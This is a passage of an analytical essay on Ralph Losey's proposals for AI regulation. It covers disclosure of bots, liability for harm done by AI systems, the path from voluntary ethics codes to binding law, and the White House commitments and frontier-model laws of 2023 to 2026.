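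His rule would not clearly have protected the students. It sets no deadline for an AI's disclosure, so Goel could have argued that telling them afterwards was enough. Article 50 does set a deadline, requiring disclosure by the time of the first interaction. California's law would not apply, because Goel was not selling anything or seeking votes.

Losey also found it hard to believe that bright engineering students had not suspected an unseen teacher called Watson. In Europe, a provider could argue in its defence that the truth was obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a specialised audience may notice more, but that knowing chatbots exist is not the same as recognising one. Goel could hardly use this defence, because he had reported that his program was indistinguishable from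 a human assistant on its task. He might do better with the Act's exemption for systems used solely for scientific research, although Watson was also answering real questions in a real course. Losey's rule has no such exemption, but an experiment of this kind needs one, because telling the students at the start would have ruined it.

The rule also fails when a person publishes what an AI writes. Suppose a campaign worker asks a chatbot for fifty posts about an election and publishes them under the worker's own name. The worker knows the chatbot is an AI, and the readers are dealing with a human being, so nobody has broken the rule. Yet the readers get machine-written propaganda, which is close to what Losey feared. California's law probably doesn't help, because it defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person.

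Under European law, a separate part of Article 50 requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission interprets this exception as requiring the reviewer to at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. Private individuals writing for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. So the campaign must either label the posts or have them reviewed and take editorial responsibility for them. This seems better than requiring a label on everything an AI has drafted, because readers would soon see the label so often that they would ignore it.

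Enforcement is a harder problem. In a comment under the post, Losey's old friend Gregory Bufithis asked which government would regulate AI, how it would punish anyone, and what it could do about Russian or Chinese bots that nobody can detect. Losey did not answer these questions, replying only that he was more optimistic and chose to hang on to his ideals. A disclosure law works best against businesses that investigators can identify and locate, which is usually not possible with foreign propagandists. In the United States, investigators may also have to unmask an account's owner to find out whether it is a bot. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), so a broad disclosure law would face a constitutional challenge, which Losey did not discuss.

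Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts) should also disclose whom it acts for. Etzioni and Losey left out this requirement. Someone the agent has harmed may care more about whom it acts for than about whether it is human, because that tells them whom to sue.

### "My A.I. did it"

Losey thought that Etzioni's first rule, which subjects an AI system to all the laws that apply to its human operator, was probably the most important of the three in the long term. Etzioni wanted to amend the common law, the part of the law that judges develop case by case, so that people could not escape responsibility by saying that their AI did something they could not understand or anticipate. "My A.I. did it" should be no excuse for illegal behaviour. Losey agreed about the excuse but not about the amendment. He believed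 the common law "already provides for such vicarious liability", meaning legal responsibility for harm done by another who acts on one's behalf, and that it only needed clarifying. He gave the point a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. Employers answer for the wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong.
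2. An AI system is to its operator as an employee is to an employer.
3. Operators therefore answer for what their AI systems do, whether or not they could have anticipated it.
4. Since the first premise is already law, judges only need to make clear that it covers AI.

The first premise is sound, but the second is doubtful. Vicarious liability holds one person liable for another's wrong, so a person must first have committed a wrong. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no duty of care to breach and no court can find it negligent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

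This helps Losey in one way, since people are responsible for how they use an instrument and cannot blame it. But they are usually liable only if they were at fault. Suppose a hotel's cleaning robot knocks over a guest because it misread a reflection on the floor. If a careless human cleaner had done this, the hotel would have to pay, however well it had trained the cleaner. With the robot, the guest must show that the hotel was negligent in choosing, testing or supervising it, or else sue the manufacturer over a defective product. A hotel that took every reasonable precaution can argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, which is the defence Etzioni wanted to abolish. Abolishing it would take a new rule, so "amend" was the better word on this point. Losey may have partly seen the difficulty, because he next asked for experienced product liability lawyers to join the team.

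*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, supports his conclusion but not his reasoning. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the flight. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal needed no legislative amendment to reach this result, but it held Air Canada liable for its own negligence, not vicariously for the chatbot's. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because a company can readily foresee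 that a chatbot will sometimes misstate its policies.

California has since put the slogan into law with AB 316, signed in October 2025 and effective from January 2026. The resulting *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* reports that some developers had tried this argument. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the robot case, the hotel could not argue that the robot acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The statute is much closer to Losey's clarification than to Etzioni's amendment, and the guest's chances are probably little better than before.

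The European Union has changed its law more. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows to be likely. Manufacturers therefore have a weak defence if they argue that they could not understand their own product. They can still escape liability for a defect they could not anticipate if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it, although member states may restrict this defence.

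The guest could use the directive to claim against the robot's manufacturer, but normally not against a hotel that merely bought the robot. Moffatt could not have used it, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, and Moffatt had lost only money.

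## How Losey relates ethics codes to enforceable law

Losey's legal proposals depend on ethics principles eventually becoming law, which he expected to happen. In *Self Regulation*, a page on AI-Ethics.com, he wrote that AI developers already regulate themselves and should continue to do so, while everyone discusses the dangers openly and develops the ethics more fully. This would eventually lead to "written standards and enforcement". He added in *Common Ground and Lawyer Work* that some government and industry regulation was "inevitable and necessary", and that an independent organisation might someday test AI systems and certify those that comply.

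Losey's account is weak where it moves from open discussion to enforcement, because he didn't explain who would take that step or why. "Enforcement" is also ambiguous because it can include self-regulation, as when an industry association expels a member for breaking its written code.

Losey supplied part of the missing step in *No Matter Who Is Right, We Need AI Ethics Work To Begin*. The papers from his planned conferences would progress from principles to model regulations and would go to government regulators and the public. Officials would then have a finished draft they could adopt.

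Losey had seen voluntary principles gain legal influence before. The Sedona Conference, where he was a member, published nonbinding principles on electronic documents, and judges began to cite them in their rulings. Lawyers' ethics codes are an even better example. The first code of the American Bar Association, a private body, had no legal force when it was issued in 1908. State courts later adopted codes of this kind, and a lawyer who breaks them today can lose the licence to practise. But in both cases judges already had power over the people concerned. AI developers need no licence to work, so a code for them can become enforceable only through a legislature, a regulator or a lawsuit.

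### Facebook's negotiating bots

Losey gives a poor example of self-regulation. He wrote that Facebook's AI researchers shut down a program in July 2017 after its negotiating bots began inventing a language that people could not understand. He cited an article in the magazine Fast Company.

The researchers had given a different reason in their paper, published that June. Their bots bargained over how to share a few books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from records of people negotiating, then practised against each other and earned points for good deals. The scoring did not reward proper English, so when both bots kept learning, their language drifted from it. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one bot learn and kept the other fixed. One of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, later objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the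 same as shutting down an AI.

Losey called the example "somewhat trivial", but the bigger problem is that it isn't really self-regulation. The researchers fixed a fault that stood in the way of their own goal. Self-regulation is only tested when the safer choice requires the developer to give up money or time, and the researchers gave up almost none.

### A safety board and a seal of approval

Losey also supported a much more demanding proposal, the National Algorithm Safety Board that computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for in a May 2017 lecture. The board would have authority over all algorithms, whether or not they count as AI. It would provide independent oversight by reviewing systems at the planning stage, continuously monitoring those in use, and analyzing failures.

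The defendant was jailed because a clerk misfiled someone else's conviction. A planning review might have led the court to check that each record belonged to the right person, and monitoring might have caught the error in a sample of files. An analysis afterward would have come too late for this defendant but could have protected later defendants.

Losey thought Shneiderman's proposal for an algorithm board was perhaps more aggressive than Elon Musk's call that summer for early work on regulation. Shneiderman based it on software already in use in hospitals, air traffic control and nuclear control rooms, which supports Losey's view that rules are needed even without superintelligence. But Losey did not discuss the board's powers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can only recommend changes, and other agencies decide whether to require them.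 An algorithm board with the same limits could not stop a dangerous system on its own authority.

His certification idea was milder. He imagined "a kind of Good Housekeeping", after the American magazine that gives its seal to household products that pass its tests. The public would then not have to take the word of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a seal helps people who can choose what they buy, and the defendant did not choose the court's software. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it tests also has a reason to be lenient.

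### Bufithis's objections

Bufithis's comment on Losey's disclosure post at e-Discovery Team covered much more than foreign bots. He asked which government would regulate AI and how, wrote that AI regulation had "long left the station", and questioned whether punishment after the fact was feasible. He thought AI moved far too fast, while lawyers were still trying to fit the technology of 2017 into the laws of 1990. He also asked how anyone could control developers who release their code on GitHub, a site where programmers worldwide share software.

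Losey ended his optimistic reply with "Light and love will win in the end, but only by our efforts". This is a decent reason to keep working, and his other writings allow better answers to some of the questions.

Losey's post partly addresses enforcement. He suggested a disclosure law, along with private lawsuits if the government failed to prosecute fraud, and he thought a "liability stick" would be very helpful. Lawsuits do not require a new regulator. They come after the harm, but they can still prevent some harm because companies and their insurers plan for them in advance.

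Losey's drafting path helps rules change faster. A legislature can impose a broad duty, such as testing a system before release, and leave the methods to technical standards, which experts revise more often than legislatures revise statutes. Losey did not make this argument, but it's a good reason to have standards as well as laws.

So far, several governments regulate AI at once. A company that does business in Europe and California has to obey the rules of both, wherever it has its headquarters. Within the United States, there is still a dispute over who should regulate AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes a plan in Congress to block state AI regulation for ten years, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress then declined to put a similar block into a defence bill, and the White House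 pursued the same goal through an executive order, which cannot by itself repeal state laws.

Bufithis was most clearly right about released code. In 2023 Losey proposed international control of AI modeled on nuclear treaties. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to hide, but anyone can copy a downloaded model and leave inspectors little to find. As with foreign bots, a court can act only against users it can identify and reach.

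### From a code to a statute

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, which makes the state a direct test of whether ethics codes lead to law. The endorsement was a concurrent resolution, which expresses the opinion of both houses but does not make law. The text of another concurrent resolution, ACR 96, is on the legislation tracker LegiScan. It contains all 23 principles in full, including the sentence about "not undirected intelligence" that had annoyed Losey.

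In 2018, the same year it endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles, the California legislature also passed the state's bot law, which is binding. The law deals with machines disclosing that they are machines, which none of the principles requires. Etzioni's disclosure rule is a much closer match, although the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced the legislature.

### The White House commitments

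In July 2023, seven companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI. The commitments included letting outside experts examine the companies' products, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). In *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI*, Losey (2023) welcomed them as "a significant step to what may later become binding law". Drawing on his long experience of negotiation, he thought it sensible to begin with the easy issues.

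Losey was somewhat suspicious of the document. He described it as something like an agreement to try to reach an agreement, and noted that the companies were promising to do what they said they already did. But he got some details wrong. The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, but Losey thought they also covered GPT-4 and the others named for comparison. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not founders of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, but he believed that Meta was.

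Losey predicted that more companies would sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, if only to suggest that their technology was as advanced as the first signers'. Six weeks later, eight more did, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023).

The commitments were supposed to last until enforceable laws replaced them. But the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that they might "perhaps forestall regulation" because Congress would feel less urgency if companies behaved well on their own. A voluntary code can serve as a first draft of a law, but Losey's theory does not allow for companies also using one to argue that no law is needed.

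His own safeguard was "trust but verify". He asked how else a customer could know that an AI company keeps confidential information confidential. He thought it was common sense for "some regulatory body" to test and approve the most powerful products before release, and he specified that this meant licensing products, not the people who use or study AI. That is much stricter than the certifier he imagined in 2017, whose approval was optional. In the same passage he insisted that no one wanted "a new FDA", but the Food and Drug Administration also requires new drugs to be approved before sale.

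Losey was right to want verification. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had by then signed the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and only information the companies had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI did best, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well without saying so, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does, so they have no good reason to rely on its promise.

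A company can also change a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for its most dangerous models. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might lower these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Another developer's lower standards could still give OpenAI a reason to lower its own, which is the kind of race the fifth Asilomar principle was meant to prevent.

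California has since limited this freedom. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists state laws on frontier models (the most advanced AI models) in California and New York. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is the best evidence for Losey's theory that codes lead to law, because companies wrote such frameworks voluntarily before the legislature made them enforceable. But companies still write much of the content, so a developer may weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

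A code may also acquire some legal force without a new statute. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* (August 2026), Losey argued that a company's response to an incident shows that it knew of the danger and sets a standard for judging its later conduct. Federal evidence rules generally stop claimants from using improvements a company makes after an incident to prove negligence in that incident, but not in a later one. The same reasoning could apply to a published code, which a claimant might cite as evidence of what reasonable care required. But a company worried about this might publish a vaguer code.

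### Losey's views in 2025 and 2026

Losey's tone varied widely in 2025. In an April post on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, he told readers afraid of AI that they were "not wrong to be cautious". In July, in *Navigating AI's Twin Perils* (Losey, 2025), he called the recent overregulation of science and technology an aberration that "must end". He still believed reasonable regulation helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. But he ruled out a slowdown because he thought the first government to achieve human-level AI would gain a tremendous military advantage, and he did not want that government to be China's.

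In the post, Losey promoted a new job, the AI Risk-Mitigation Officer. The officer would audit a company's AI systems before release, plan for malfunctions, train staff in ethics and work with the company's lawyers. Losey also expected such officers to lobby governments for balanced rules. The audits are a good idea, but an officer who can't delay a launch can only give advice. Losey didn't say whether the officer would have that power, and he wrote that the job was not to slow progress.

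Losey argued that an objective officer could have prevented the failures of MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software behind two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The example counts against him, because Boeing already had employees who checked its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the aircraft crashed anyway. Employees in that role need independence as well as expertise.

Losey also feared that the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published that month, could stifle chatbots and drive companies out of Europe. Yet the code was close to what he had predicted in 2017, because independent experts drafted written standards after wide consultation and the AI Act supplied the penalties. The code was voluntary, but companies could follow it to show that they complied with the Act. Within weeks OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and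 Anthropic had all signed it, although Meta refused.

He has written less about regulation since then. Losey's résumé (2026) lists seven posts from the first half of 2026, none of which has regulation in its title. In *Five Faces of the Black Box*, published in March, Losey (2026) advised lawyers to judge AI by its results and not its process, because nobody can trace an answer through hundreds of billions of connections. Eleven days earlier he had written that AI companies were "largely self-regulating", which left users to verify what AI produces. In 2017 he had expected self-regulation to lead to standards and enforcement, but nine years later he still described it as the norm, even though California's law had been in force for more than two months.

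Since *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), courts have punished lawyers who cited cases invented by a chatbot in their filings. Losey's posts refer to the legal scholar Damien Charlotin's catalogue of such decisions, which grew from over 200 in July 2025 to almost a thousand by February 2026. Wider use of AI and closer attention from judges must explain part of the increase. Still, many lawyers fail to check chatbot output despite their training, an enforceable code and a strong personal reason to do so, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

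Losey returned to accountability in the autumn of 2026. e-Discovery Team's summary of one essay mentions reversibility and contestability, meaning that people should be able to undo and challenge an AI system's decisions. This is close to the redress that the ACM's council asked for in 2017, though the summary does not mention a law to guarantee it.

Losey's position has changed mostly on how much law he wants. He has consistently wanted developers to take the lead, with some regulation and independent checks. In 2017 he called for work on global regulations to begin at once, and in 2023 he supported approval before release. By July 2025 he was warning mainly against too much regulation, and he did not mention approval before release in his long post on managing AI risk. He may have shifted partly because there was hardly any AI law to object to in 2017.
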